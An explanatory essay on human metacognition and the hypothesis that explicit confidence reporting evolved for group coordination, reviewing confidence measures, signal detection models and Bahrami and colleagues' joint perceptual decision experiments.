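# Metacognition and group decisions: did the ability to report confidence evolve for sharing it?

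## What is metacognition, and why might it need a social explanation?

Metacognition is the capacity to represent, monitor or control one's own cognitive processes, such as perceiving, remembering and deciding. For example, a person sets a reminder because she knows the limits of her memory, and a student picks which lecture to revise by judging how well he understood each one (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition*). The psychologist John Flavell introduced the idea in the 1970s, and much of the early research was about how individuals learn and remember. More recently, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, suggest that part of metacognition has a social purpose, and that people can report on their own thinking because such reports help two or more people carry out a shared task.

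Reporting confidence can help people settle a disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Omar are on a beach at night when a faint light flashes once, out at sea. Ruth thinks it was to the left of the lighthouse, and Omar thinks it was to the right. If they say only "left" and "right", they have no basis for choosing between the two. But if Ruth adds "I'm fairly sure" and Omar admits that he barely saw it, they have a reason to search on the left. "I'm fairly sure" is a statement about Ruth's own perception rather than about the sea, so Omar could not have worked it out by looking harder at the water.

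The reason is a good one only if Ruth is right more often when she says "fairly sure" than when she doesn't, and if she and Omar mean roughly the same thing by it. Neither condition is guaranteed. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (2022) cites an early psychologist's remark that some observers are nearly always confident and others seldom are.

Confidence, in the technical sense, is an agent's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct. In *Metacognition and Confidence*, Fleming (2024) distinguishes it from certainty about the world, such as the belief that the sun will very probably rise tomorrow. Ruth's confidence is a belief about her own judgment.

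### Monitoring with and without a report

Shea and colleagues call a control process metacognitive only if it uses a representation of some property of a cognitive process. This is narrower than the usual definition, "thinking about thinking", which could cover any mental process that influences another. Their example is a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the group also carries information about how reliable that estimate is. If the brain uses that spread to set how much influence the estimate has, the process counts as metacognition on this account, even if the person feels and says nothing.

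Implicit metacognition is automatic monitoring within one agent. It requires neither working memory (the small store of what a person is currently thinking about) nor a report. Explicit metacognition is conscious, uses working memory and lets the person say "I'm sure" or "I'm not so sure". Shea and colleagues call these system 1 and system 2 metacognition, after the division between fast, parallel, automatic thought and slow, serial, effortful thought.

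Skilled typists show both kinds. After hitting a wrong key, they are slightly slower on the next keystroke, and they can often also say that they made a mistake. In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated these two responses in an experiment that Frith (2012) retells in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*. The experimenters silently corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors that the typists had not made. The typists slowed down after their real errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Their reports, however, largely followed what was on the screen. Many accepted the blame for inserted errors and did not realize that they had made the corrected ones.

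Typists may even repair errors without being able to report them. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected nearly 15,000 errors from people typing dictated words against a deadline, and asked after each word whether they had made a mistake. When a word contained an error and the typist had pressed backspace, the typist denied any error 19% of the time in the first study and 10% in the second. In the second study, typists were also asked after each denial whether they had tried to correct an error, and they still denied 61% of those attempts. Forgetting explains this poorly, because people usually forget the middle of a sequence most, and the unreported repairs did not cluster in the middle of words. But typists also claimed a correction on 825 trials in which they had never pressed backspace, so some of the denials may be careless answers.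 Logan and Crump's result is harder to attribute to carelessness, because the keystrokes and the reports differed systematically.

Researchers disagree about whether "explicit" metacognition simply means conscious metacognition. For Frith, implicit processes are automatic and run without awareness, and he leaves open whether implicit self-monitoring counts as metacognition at all. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, require explicit metacognition to be conscious and also to depend on working memory, so that a second demanding task will disrupt it. By this definition, a feeling that a word was easy to read may be conscious but still implicit, if it arises automatically and a heavier mental load doesn't affect it.

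Experimenters often use "implicit" and "explicit" in a third way, to describe how metacognition is measured. Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, played people a sequence of tones. Before hearing a second sequence to compare with it, one group stated whether they remembered the first, and another placed a high or low bet on getting the comparison right. The bets distinguished later successes from failures better than the statements did, and the paper counts bets as implicit and statements as explicit. Yet a person deciding how much to bet on her own memory is probably thinking consciously and with effort, which Heyes and colleagues would call explicit. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, offer a way to avoid this confusion by separating three questions: whether a behaviour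 is about another behaviour, whether it requires a representation of one's own mental state, and whether the person has conscious access to that representation.

### Three ways to grade confidence

When people state their confidence in each answer as a number, researchers can compare those numbers with whether the answers were correct. In a made-up example, Ruth and Omar each answer twenty left-or-right questions and give the probability that each answer is right.

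| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given with higher confidence | 10 at "90%", 9 correct | 12 at "95%", 9 correct |
| Answers given with lower confidence | 10 at "60%", 6 correct | 8 at "85%", 6 correct |
| Accuracy overall | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Calibration | exact at both levels | off by 20 and 10 points |
| Metacognitive bias | none (average confidence 75%) | 16 points too high (average 91%) |
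| Metacognitive sensitivity | higher confidence on 9 of 15 correct answers and 1 of 5 wrong ones | higher confidence on 9 of 15 correct answers and 3 of 5 wrong ones |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Ruth is perfectly calibrated, because nine in ten of her "90%" answers are right and six in ten of her "60%" answers are. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to report too much or too little confidence, and Omar reports too much. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates an agent's correct answers from its wrong ones. If one of Ruth's correct answers and one of her wrong ones are picked at random, the correct one has a 70% chance of having the higher confidence, counting ties as half. For Omar the figure is 50%, which is no better than chance.

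Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer such measures to a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy, because a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence distorts the correlation. They also warn that sensitivity rises when the task gets easier, so they divide a person's sensitivity by that of an ideal observer with the same task performance. They call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. Fleming notes that later work has questioned whether the ratio is as independent of performance and bias as its inventors hoped.

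A single score can combine calibration and sensitivity. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that lower is better. It breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + C − R

Here a is overall accuracy, C is the average squared miscalibration, and R, for resolution, measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. The first part is 0.1875 for both people. Ruth has C = 0 and R = 0.0225, so she scores 0.165. Omar has C = 0.028 and R = 0, so he scores about 0.216. He would have scored 0.1875 if he had said "75%" every time, so his finer distinctions, taken at face value, make his score worse.

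One of Omar's two faults is easier for someone else to correct than the other. A listener who knew his record could subtract 16 points from every confidence rating he gives and get roughly accurate numbers, but this wouldn't show which of his answers are wrong. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a person who is right 60% of the time and says "90%" on every correct answer and "80%" on every error. She is overconfident by 26 points on average, but a listener who knew this pattern could tell which of her answers were right.

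Calibration and bias are different, although many authors treat them as the same. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, for example, equates high calibration with low bias. But someone who says "100%" on half of her answers and "50%" on the rest, and is right three times in four on both halves, has no overall bias and poor calibration. Bias is also under strategic control, as *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* points out, because anyone can decide to use the top of the scale. This matters as soon as other people are listening.

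### How one piece of evidence gives both a choice and a confidence

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, explains why confidence should track accuracy. Suppose the flash of light is equally likely to be on the left, which has a value of −1, or on the right, which has a value of +1. The observer's decision process receives that value plus random noise, because the light is faint and nerve cells are unreliable. The observer compares the sum, x, with a criterion of zero, answering "left" if x is below it and "right" if x is above it.

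The sign of x settles the choice, and its distance from the criterion gives the confidence. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the probability that the choice is correct is

1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|/σ²))

With σ = 1, Ruth's evidence might be −1.5 and Omar's +0.2. She answers "left" with 95% confidence, and he answers "right" with 60% confidence. They saw the same flash, but the noise in their evidence differed. An observer of this kind is right 84% of the time. When noise pushes the evidence to the wrong side of the criterion, it usually doesn't push it far. The evidence is on average about 0.5 from the criterion on errors and about 1.3 on correct answers. Confidence therefore tends to be lower on errors, even without a separate process for detecting them.

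To turn the strength of evidence into a probability, an observer needs some idea of how noisy her own perception is. If Ruth's noise, σ, were twice as large, the same evidence of −1.5 would justify a confidence of only 68%. *Modality independent or modality specific* distinguishes models in which people adjust for their own sensory noise from models in which they use distance alone.

The leading theory equates confidence with the probability of being correct, but behavioural tests of it have had mixed results, according to *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*. When a visual illusion biases people's choices, it often biases their confidence too, according to Fleming. Recent models, such as the one in *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, therefore include separate noise in the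 confidence stage, in addition to the noise in the senses.

A confidence report may not involve any knowledge of oneself, since the distance of x from the criterion is a fact about the evidence about a light. Fleming and colleagues point out that a person could rate their confidence from information about the stimulus alone, without representing their own decision. The best reason to think that confidence reports often involve more than this comes from brain damage. Friedemann and colleagues describe patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex who judged the accuracy of their own perceptual decisions poorly, although their judgments about their own memory were intact. In other cases, damage has affected metacognition but not performance on the task itself. Heyes and colleagues conclude that explicit metacognition typically comes from a second computation, which uses more than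 the evidence behind the choice.

### What is the reportable kind for?

Implicit monitoring already helps the individual in many ways. It lets the brain give more weight to the more reliable of two senses, and it makes typists slow down after an error. Shea and colleagues describe a neurological patient who adapted her behaviour to the difficulty of a task although she had no conscious experience of mental effort. Many animals also seem to act on their own uncertainty. Ordinary trial-and-error learning can tune all of this without working memory.

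Explicit metacognition seems less useful by comparison. It is slow, competes with other thinking, and is often wrong. The typists, for example, took the blame for errors they had not made. In another experiment Frith describes, people chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained why they preferred it. On some trials, the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. More than half the time, they didn't notice and justified a choice they had not made.

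People do use explicit metacognition for their own benefit, as the reminder and the revision timetable show. But much monitoring happens without it, so an explanation based only on individual uses must still show that those uses were enough to bring the ability about. This leaves room for a social explanation. Shea and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask what is left for explicit metacognition to do if implicit metacognition is so pervasive in humans and other animals.

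## What does the supra-personal control hypothesis claim?

Shea and colleagues argue that explicit metacognition becomes useful when the processes that need controlling are in two different people. Within one person, ordinary learning is enough. Suppose Ruth is trying to locate a boat by its light and the sound of its engine. When mist makes her sight less reliable, her brain can learn from experience to rely more on her hearing. It can use any internal sign that tends to go with errors, such as how much the signals from her neurons differ, how long a process takes, or whether two incompatible responses are active at once.

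Now suppose that Omar watches for the light while Ruth listens for the engine. The best estimate of the boat's position still depends on how reliable each signal is, but neither person's learning processes have access to the neurons in the other's brain. One of them has to select some information about reliability and communicate it in a form the other can use, such as "I can hardly see it". Shea and colleagues propose that explicit metacognition exists to select and broadcast such information. They call the result supra-personal cognitive control, meaning control of the cognitive processes of two or more agents working on a shared task.

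They don't claim that all joint action depends on this. Two people can synchronize their movements just by watching each other's limbs. Frith describes an experiment by Natalie Sebanz and colleagues in which participants pressed a left button for red and a right button for green. The signal also pointed left or right, which was irrelevant to the task, and participants were slower when it pointed away from the correct button. The effect disappeared when a participant responded only to red, with one button, but it returned when a second person sat alongside and responded to green. People apparently can't help representing a partner's half of the task, even when it slows them down. Frith cites similar results for tracking what another person can see or believes. But these experiments don't show that people automatically register how reliable a partner's perception is, which is the information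 Ruth needs from Omar.

### When does a signal count as metacognitive?

Shea and colleagues distinguish metacognitive information from metacognitive representation. Information is only correlation, so in their line-length example the spread of firing rates carries information even if the brain doesn't use it. The spread becomes the basis of a representation only when the brain uses it for control. By this definition, much cognitive control is not metacognitive. A person who keeps working because she wants to finish a chapter is guided by a goal, which is not a representation of a cognitive process.

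In *The Meanings of Metacognition*, Nagel (2014) denies that weighting the senses by their reliability is metacognition. She uses fellow philosopher Joëlle Proust's requirement that in metacognition, one part of the mind must evaluate or represent another. When vision becomes noisier, a wider spread of neurons fires, and according to the research Nagel cites, this automatically reduces vision's contribution to the combined estimate, so no second process has to measure the spread and adjust a weight.

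The hypothesis is compatible with this objection, because both sides agree that a single brain can weight its own senses well without reporting confidence. But the disagreement affects what explicit metacognition would have to add. If Shea and colleagues are right, it can make an existing representation of reliability available to other people. If Nagel is right, no such representation exists yet in cases like this one, and the mind has to construct it.

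### Three kinds of work

Shea and colleagues propose that people use explicit metacognition to make signals reportable, to work out what those signals mean for action, and to infer them from weak cues.

A signal is reportable when it is conscious in their sense, meaning that a person can use it in speech, reasoning and memory without further processing. Ruth's uncertainty is conscious in this sense if she can mention it to Omar. But she could equally use it in private reasoning, so people's ability to report their confidence doesn't show that reporting is its purpose.

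Once someone has said "I'm not sure", the pair must decide what to do. They might try harder, start again, or give that person's opinion less weight. An experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, which Nagel describes, shows that the same signal can have different effects depending on how people interpret it. The experimenters asked participants to recall either six occasions when they had behaved assertively, which was fairly easy, or twelve, which was hard. Those asked for twelve later rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty as evidence about their character. This effect disappeared when the experimenters suggested that background music was interfering with recall.

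People can also learn to reverse the meaning of a signal. They normally judge a trivia statement more likely to be true if it is printed in a sharper colour contrast. In another experiment that Nagel describes, participants treated ease of reading as a sign of falsehood after a short training period in which the high-contrast statements were false. They did the same with statements that felt easy because the words had flashed on the screen earlier. This supports the idea that people learn what such signals mean. But the participants reported no awareness that the contrast had affected their judgments, so they may not have learned the new meaning through explicit metacognition.

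People must rely on inference when they have no direct signal to report. A person might notice, for instance, that she took a long time to answer and conclude that she is unsure. Shea and colleagues suppose that people usually have direct access to their confidence in what they have just seen, but must infer how easy something will be to learn. They expect direct reports to match accuracy fairly closely and inferred ones to be wrong more often.

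Making signals reportable is the only part that is specifically about communication. A student has to infer how much he will remember and decide what a feeling of difficulty means even when he is alone with a textbook.

What people report must be brief because working memory is limited. There is some evidence that people under mental load stop using several separate cues and rely on a single summary, and "I'm fairly sure" may be such a summary. Shea and colleagues ask whether these summaries have a special format, such as signal strength multiplied by precision, that makes them comparable between people. Finding such a format would be good evidence for the hypothesis, because a signal for private use wouldn't need a scale shared with other people.

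### Joint tasks and teaching

People can share metacognitive information while doing a task together, which Shea and colleagues call synchronic control, or to prepare someone for a later task, which they call diachronic control. Ruth and Omar are an example of synchronic control. Players in team sports also tell each other during a match how confident they are, and mock jurors consider both how confident a witness is and how well that confidence has matched the facts.

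Teaching is an example of the second. When someone trying to name as many animals as possible runs out of ideas, another person can teach her to go through smaller categories, such as farm animals and then pets. She can later use this strategy alone when her memory fails. Through discussion, a group can also agree on what a feeling of difficulty means and how to respond to it.

Omar's "I barely saw it" helps only if he is right less often when he says it, whereas the advice about farm animals can work even if nobody involved judges their own accuracy well. Experiments in which pairs benefit from exchanging confidence are therefore evidence about joint tasks, and don't show that explicit metacognition evolved for teaching.

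### How it differs from mind-reading

Shea and colleagues hypothesize that metacognition represents the speaker's own mind and that communication is essential to its function. In their example of a rabbit hunt, it lets one hunter tell another that his own view of the rabbit is reliable at the moment. An older view holds that metacognition is for mentalizing, which means perceiving or inferring what other people think, want or know. In that case, it would let one hunter infer that the other has seen the rabbit.

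The listener may still need to mentalize, because "I barely saw it" gives Ruth a reason to discount Omar's answer only if she understands what it implies about him. Frith also suggests that people might read a partner's confidence from the speed and vigour of his behaviour, perhaps more accurately than they judge their own. Ruth could then learn something about Omar's reliability without Omar selecting or broadcasting anything.

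The hypothesis developed from Frith's 2012 essay, which proposed that improving social interaction is the major function of explicit metacognition, and possibly its only one. Frith's version was broader. He counted mentalizing, which is explaining other people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, as explicit metacognition, whereas the 2014 paper treats it separately. He also thought explicit metacognition helps people share resources fairly by giving them a sense of responsibility for their actions. In one study he cites, players punished others who contributed too little to a common pool, but not those who were only following written instructions.

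The two papers also treat language differently. Frith believes the ability to share experiences emerged before language, and says people could have shared them through gestures. The 2014 paper allows that early humans may already have had language when explicit metacognition evolved.

Frith offers an explanation for why people are so often wrong about themselves, as the typists and the jam tasters were. He speculates that the content of explicit metacognition starts as a blank slate, which people fill mainly through conversation, stories and pictures. In his view, people are very responsive to what others tell them because they have no direct contact with their own cognitive processes. His intuition is that discussion will make their accounts more accurate over generations. But a group could also settle on a false account, particularly of processes that nobody can check.

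### Related ideas about reasoning

Other researchers have suggested social functions for closely related abilities. Nagel (2013), in *The social value of reasoning*, explains Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that conscious reasoning evolved so that people could produce and evaluate arguments. Because it is easy to say something false, listeners have reason to ignore claims they can't take on trust. An argument can persuade them by starting from premises they already accept. One piece of evidence is that about 80% of small groups solve the Wason selection task, a test of deductive reasoning, compared with about 10% of individuals. Arguments are therefore useful when a listener doesn't trust the speaker enough to rely on a confidence report such as "I'm sure." Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber assume, without adequate argument,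 that persuading other people is an evolutionary advantage.

Nagel is interested in source monitoring, or keeping track of whether one saw something, felt it, inferred it or heard it from someone else. About a quarter of the world's languages require speakers to mark such distinctions grammatically. These distinctions are a poor guide to reliability. For example, a doctor's opinion that someone is ill may be more reliable than the person's own feeling. Nagel concludes that the main function of source monitoring is probably social, since it helps speakers judge which of their claims others will accept without being given reasons. She mentions Frith's stronger view, that monitoring one's certainty is also primarily social, but takes no position on it.

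### Four claims of different strength

The claim that explicit metacognition is "for" supra-personal control can mean several things, and Shea and colleagues aren't equally committed to all of them.

1. Explicit metacognition helps people coordinate now, when success depends on processes in two or more of them.
2. It evolved because it made more sophisticated cooperation possible.
3. Using it alone, to control one's own thinking, came later, as a side effect.
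4. System 2 itself, meaning slow and effortful thought as a whole, evolved to select, construct and broadcast metacognitive representations.

Evidence that reporting confidence helps people coordinate now doesn't show that the ability evolved for that purpose. People type with their fingers, but fingers didn't evolve for typing. Shea and colleagues say they don't have room to assess the evolutionary claim properly, and they leave open whether the selection was genetic, cultural or both.

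The idea that solitary use came second is surprising because, as Shea and colleagues acknowledge, it is probably the most obvious use of explicit metacognition in everyday life. Shea (2024) later gave another form of metacognition a role in private thought, arguing in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that when people reason, a feeling gives them the sense that a conclusion follows from its premises. This is compatible with the earlier hypothesis because Shea classes the feeling as procedural metacognition, which need not involve a report. But on this account, people can use metacognition in conscious reasoning without telling anyone.

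The claim about system 2 as a whole is the least secure, and Shea and colleagues present it only as a possibility. People use slow, deliberate thought for many tasks unrelated to confidence, such as proving a theorem in geometry or solving a hard anagram. System 2 may also not be a separate system. Nagel (2014) explains in *Intuition, reflection, and the command of knowledge* that two leading theorists, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, stopped using the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because the real contrast is between kinds of processing. In a related account by Peter Carruthers, reflection consists of repeated cycles of intuitive thought, with working memory carrying the result of one cycle to the next. If so, it is harder to say what single thing evolved for broadcasting. Shea and colleagues say their main proposal doesn't depend on the details of dual-systems theory, but the claim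 about system 2 as a whole depends on them much more.

### What the hypothesis predicts

Shea and colleagues make four predictions. The first three are about new joint tasks, which people haven't yet practised enough to do automatically.

The hypothesis predicts that preventing people from sharing metacognitive information will harm their joint performance in a way that preventing them from discussing the task itself will not. For instance, Ruth and Omar might be allowed to describe the light but not to say how sure they are. This is the most distinctive prediction because it separates the effect of sharing confidence from the general benefit of conversation. A positive result would still show only that sharing confidence is useful now, not that the ability to report it evolved for that purpose.

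**Cognitive load.** A second demanding task should impair joint performance by making the metacognitive information people share less accurate or more limited, but it should have little effect on control that is already automatic. Experimenters would have to measure people's reports as well as their joint decisions, since distraction may impair performance in many other ways.

People who score higher on measures of general intelligence should do better at these tasks, because working memory is important for both. A positive result would be weak evidence, because we would expect more intelligent people to do better at many unfamiliar tasks anyway.

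If non-human animals lack explicit metacognition, they should fail a test that rewards high bets on decisions that are probably wrong and punishes high bets on decisions that are probably right. An experimenter could train an animal to bet on its own decisions in the usual way, then switch to this reversed rule. Shea and colleagues think that an animal with explicit metacognition could learn the new rule. In existing experiments, a "high confidence" signal in the brain may simply trigger the search for a reward.

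Passing this last test might not require explicit metacognition. Shea and colleagues say that automatic learning can use metacognitive information like any other cue, so an animal might learn the reversal by trial and error. The people who learned to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood also seem to have done so without noticing. If animals failed the test, that would fit any theory that explicit metacognition is unique to humans, including one in which it evolved for solitary planning.

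When they published the hypothesis, Shea and colleagues described the evidence for it as limited. They cited preliminary findings that instructions and beliefs easily influence explicit metacognition, and experiments in which pairs made better perceptual decisions when they could tell each other how sure they were.

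## When do two people decide better than the better of them?

Two people who pool their judgments usually do better than the worse of them, but beating the better one is harder. If Ruth has much sharper eyes than Omar, perhaps she should ignore him. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) summarized earlier research as showing that groups rarely outperform their best members. Psychologists had suggested that this happens because people make less effort in company, compete with each other, or go along with the group.

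One exception was a 2001 study by Robert Sorkin and colleagues, in which participants tried to detect signals alone and in groups. The groups were more sensitive than their members had been alone. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, point out that Sorkin's model treats a group much like a single brain combining sight and touch. In the model, each member passes on both what she perceived and how noisy her perception is, and the group gives the noisier signals less weight. A group that managed this would never do worse than its best member. Sorkin's groups fell short of the model, and adding members helped less than it predicted.

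Bahrami, Frith and colleagues doubted that two people can exchange as much information as two senses in one brain. Their 2010 study compared several possibilities for what partners communicate. It is the main experimental basis for the idea that sharing confidence improves joint decisions.

### The task and the measure

In *Joint perceptual decision-making*, the two members of each pair, or dyad, sat at right angles to each other in a dark room, each in front of a screen. On each trial they saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained a ring of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the others, and the task was to say whether this was the first display or the second.

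Each participant first chose privately. If the two choices matched, that was the pair's answer. If they differed, the partners talked for as long as they liked and settled on a joint answer. They then found out who had been right.

The contrast difference varied, so some trials were much harder than others. For each person, the researchers plotted how often he chose the second display against the contrast in the second display minus the contrast in the first. This curve, the psychometric function, rises from near 0 to near 1, and it rises more steeply for a more reliable observer. Its maximum slope, s, measures perceptual sensitivity. If the noise in a person's perception follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

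s = 1 / (σ√(2π))

so half as much noise means twice the slope. The researchers fitted a curve to the pair's joint answers in the same way. Collective benefit is the pair's slope divided by the slope of its better member. If it is above 1, the pair did better than either person.

Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011) show in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* that the number of errors is inversely proportional to the slope if the trials evenly cover a wide range of difficulty. A pair with a collective benefit of 1.25 would therefore make a fifth fewer errors than its better member.

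### Four models of what partners tell each other

In the **coin flip** model, the partners share only their choices and toss a coin when they disagree. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities that each of them says "second". The pair says "second" whenever both do, and half the time when only one does. This gives a probability of P₁P₂ + ½[P₁(1 − P₂) + P₂(1 − P₁)], which simplifies to (P₁ + P₂)/2. The pair's curve is the average of the two individual curves, and so is its slope:

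s = (s₁ + s₂)/2

In the **better member** model, the partners again share only their choices, but they learn from feedback which of them is more accurate and always follow that person:

s = max(s₁, s₂)

Bahrami and colleagues introduced the **weighted confidence sharing** model, in which each partner communicates the strength of his evidence relative to his own noise. Let c be the true contrast difference, which is positive if the target is in the second display. Partner i perceives xᵢ, which is c plus noise with standard deviation σᵢ, and communicates zᵢ = xᵢ/σᵢ. The sign of z is his answer and its size is his confidence. If all contrast differences are equally likely, the probability that his answer is correct is H(|z|), where H is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a z of 0.5 means 69% confidence and a z of 1.5 means 93%.

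The pair chooses the second display if z₁ + z₂ is positive. When the partners disagree, this means following the more confident one. The slope follows in four steps:

1. Each zᵢ has a mean of c/σᵢ and a variance of 1.
2. If the partners' errors are independent, the sum has a mean of c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂) and a variance of 2.
3. The pair therefore says "second" with probability H(c(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2).
4. An individual's curve is H(c/σ), so the pair behaves like one observer whose 1/σ equals (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Slope is proportional to 1/σ, so

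s = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

**Direct signal sharing** is Sorkin's model, in which the partners communicate xᵢ and σᵢ separately. The best rule is then to add up xᵢ/σᵢ², which gives a noisy partner less influence than xᵢ/σᵢ does. The same steps lead to

s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

The table shows what each model predicts if the better member has a slope of 1.

| Slope of the worse member | Coin flip | Better member | Weighted confidence sharing | Direct signal sharing |
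|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.04 |

With a partner at 0.8, the two sharing models predict almost the same result, with more than a fifth fewer errors than the better member would make alone. With a partner at 0.3, direct signal sharing still reduces errors slightly, but weighted confidence sharing increases them by about 9%.

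Let r be the worse member's slope divided by the better member's. Under weighted confidence sharing, the collective benefit is (1 + r)/√2. When r is less than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, this is below 1, and the pair does worse than its better member. Under direct signal sharing, the collective benefit is √(1 + r²), which is never below 1.

### How an honest partner can make things worse

Following the more confident partner can do harm even when both partners are honest and well calibrated. Suppose Ruth's noise is 1 and Omar's is 3.33, so his sensitivity is 0.3 times hers. On one trial, Ruth perceives a difference of +0.5 and Omar perceives −2. Ruth's z is 0.5, so she is 69% confident that the target was in the second display. Omar's z is −0.6, so he is 73% confident that it was in the first. They should go with Omar under the rule of weighted confidence sharing. But someone who knew both perceptions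 and both noise levels would calculate a 62% probability that Ruth is right.

Ruth's weak impression is evidence about how hard the trial was, as well as about the answer. Because she sees well, it suggests that the contrast difference was small. If it was, Omar's strong impression is probably mostly noise. His 73% is accurate across all the trials on which he feels that confident, but too high for those on which Ruth is unsure.

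This problem arises because difficulty varies. In the earlier example of a flash to the left or right of a lighthouse, the signal always had the same strength, and calibrated confidence depended on x/σ² rather than x/σ. If Ruth and Omar followed the more confident person in that example, they would do as well as if they shared their signals directly, and there would be no threshold at 0.41.

The formulas also assume that the partners make independent errors. If their noise is correlated at ρ, the slope for weighted confidence sharing becomes (s₁ + s₂)/√(2(1 + ρ)). With a correlation of 0.5, the worse member would need at least 73% of the better member's sensitivity for the pair to outperform the better member. With a perfect correlation, sharing confidence is no better than tossing a coin to choose between the partners' answers.

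On some tasks, pairs can do better than direct signal sharing allows. Migdał and colleagues consider problems where each person either knows the answer or knows that he is guessing, and anyone who knows it can convince the others. The pair's slope is then s₁ + s₂, so even a weak partner helps. The Wason selection task is closer to this case than the contrast task is, because someone with a good argument can convince a group, while nobody can prove that a patch looked darker a moment ago.

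### The four experiments

The table below gives the results of the 2010 study. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference.

| Experiment | Pairs | Compared with the better member | Compared with weighted confidence sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same stimuli for both partners | 15 | Better: t(14) = 5.24, p < 0.001 | No significant difference: p > 0.1 |
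| 2. No added noise | 11 | Better: t(10) = 3.38, p = 0.007 | No significant difference |
| 2. Noise for both partners | 11 | Better: t(10) = 2.50, p = 0.03 | No significant difference |
| 2. Noise for one partner | 11 | No significant difference: t(21) = 0.68, p = 0.54 | No significant difference |
| 3. No communication except choices | 14 | No significant difference: t(13) = 0.18, p = 0.85 | Worse: t(13) = 5.91, p < 0.0001 |
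| 4. No feedback | 11 | Better: t(10) = 2.68, p = 0.022 | No significant difference: t(10) = 1.16, p = 0.27 |

In the first experiment, the worse member of each pair had more than half the sensitivity of the better one. The pairs beat their better members, which neither the coin flip model nor the better member model allows. But both sharing models fitted the results, because they make nearly the same predictions for partners of similar sensitivity.

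To tell those two models apart, the researchers needed partners with very different abilities. In the second experiment, they secretly added visual noise to the patches shown to one partner, both or neither, chosen at random on each trial. When only one partner's patches were noisy, the pairs did significantly worse than direct signal sharing predicted (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001), but not significantly worse than weighted confidence sharing predicted.

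On average, the pairs in this unequal condition did about as well as their better members. The evidence that partners can harm each other came from the most unequal cases. When the worse member had less than 0.4 times the better member's sensitivity, most measurements showed a collective benefit below 1. The researchers plotted collective benefit against the ratio of the partners' sensitivities for all conditions. Weighted confidence sharing predicts a straight line with a slope and intercept of 0.71 each, and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of 0.74.

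This fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The 44 points came from only 11 pairs, so they were not independent. Both ratios also have the same denominator, the better member's sensitivity. If that sensitivity is underestimated, both ratios rise, which creates some correlation even if similarity has no effect.

In the third experiment, the partners saw each other's choices and received feedback, but they could not talk. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. These pairs did no better than their better members. They had plenty of opportunity to learn which of them was more accurate overall, but they couldn't work out from this who had seen the target on a particular trial.

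Pairs in the fourth experiment could talk but never found out who was right, and they still did better than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues concluded that pairs needed communication, but not feedback, to gain a collective benefit. They qualify this in their 2012 paper with a later study, in which pairs without feedback gained nothing at first but improved with practice and by the end did as well as pairs with feedback. The model doesn't account for this learning because it assumes that partners share confidence equally well throughout.

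### What the data left open

The 2010 study ruled out the coin-flip and better-member models for similar partners who can talk. It also ruled out optimal direct signal sharing. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not exclude the possibility that partners communicated the contrast and its reliability separately and then combined them badly, but they thought this unlikely because they never heard a pair do it.

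The evidence for weighted confidence sharing is mostly that the pairs' results did not differ significantly from the model's predictions. Each experiment had only 11 to 15 pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The stronger evidence is that no other model predicted both a gain for similar partners and a loss for very different ones.

The usual explanations for poor group performance don't account for this pattern well. Bahrami and colleagues note that participants made their own choices before they talked, which limits pressure to conform, and had no financial reason to compete. In the experiments with feedback, both partners saw who had been wrong, so neither could avoid responsibility for a mistake. Similar and dissimilar partners also worked in the same social setting, but only the similar ones gained.

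The third experiment doesn't show that conversation is necessary, because the partners couldn't share their confidence in any form. Asher Koriat later examined whether simply taking the more confident answer could replace the discussion, as did Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues in *Does interaction matter?* (2014).

What the partners said also bears on the supra-personal control hypothesis. A separate analysis of their conversations, described in the 2012 paper, found that they often talked about their confidence, using phrases such as "I was not so sure", and hardly ever invented a numerical scale. This is roughly what Shea and colleagues would expect, since these phrases are short verbal reports about one's own perception. But the experiments did not include the most distinctive test of the hypothesis, which would be to let people discuss the patches without letting them discuss their confidence.

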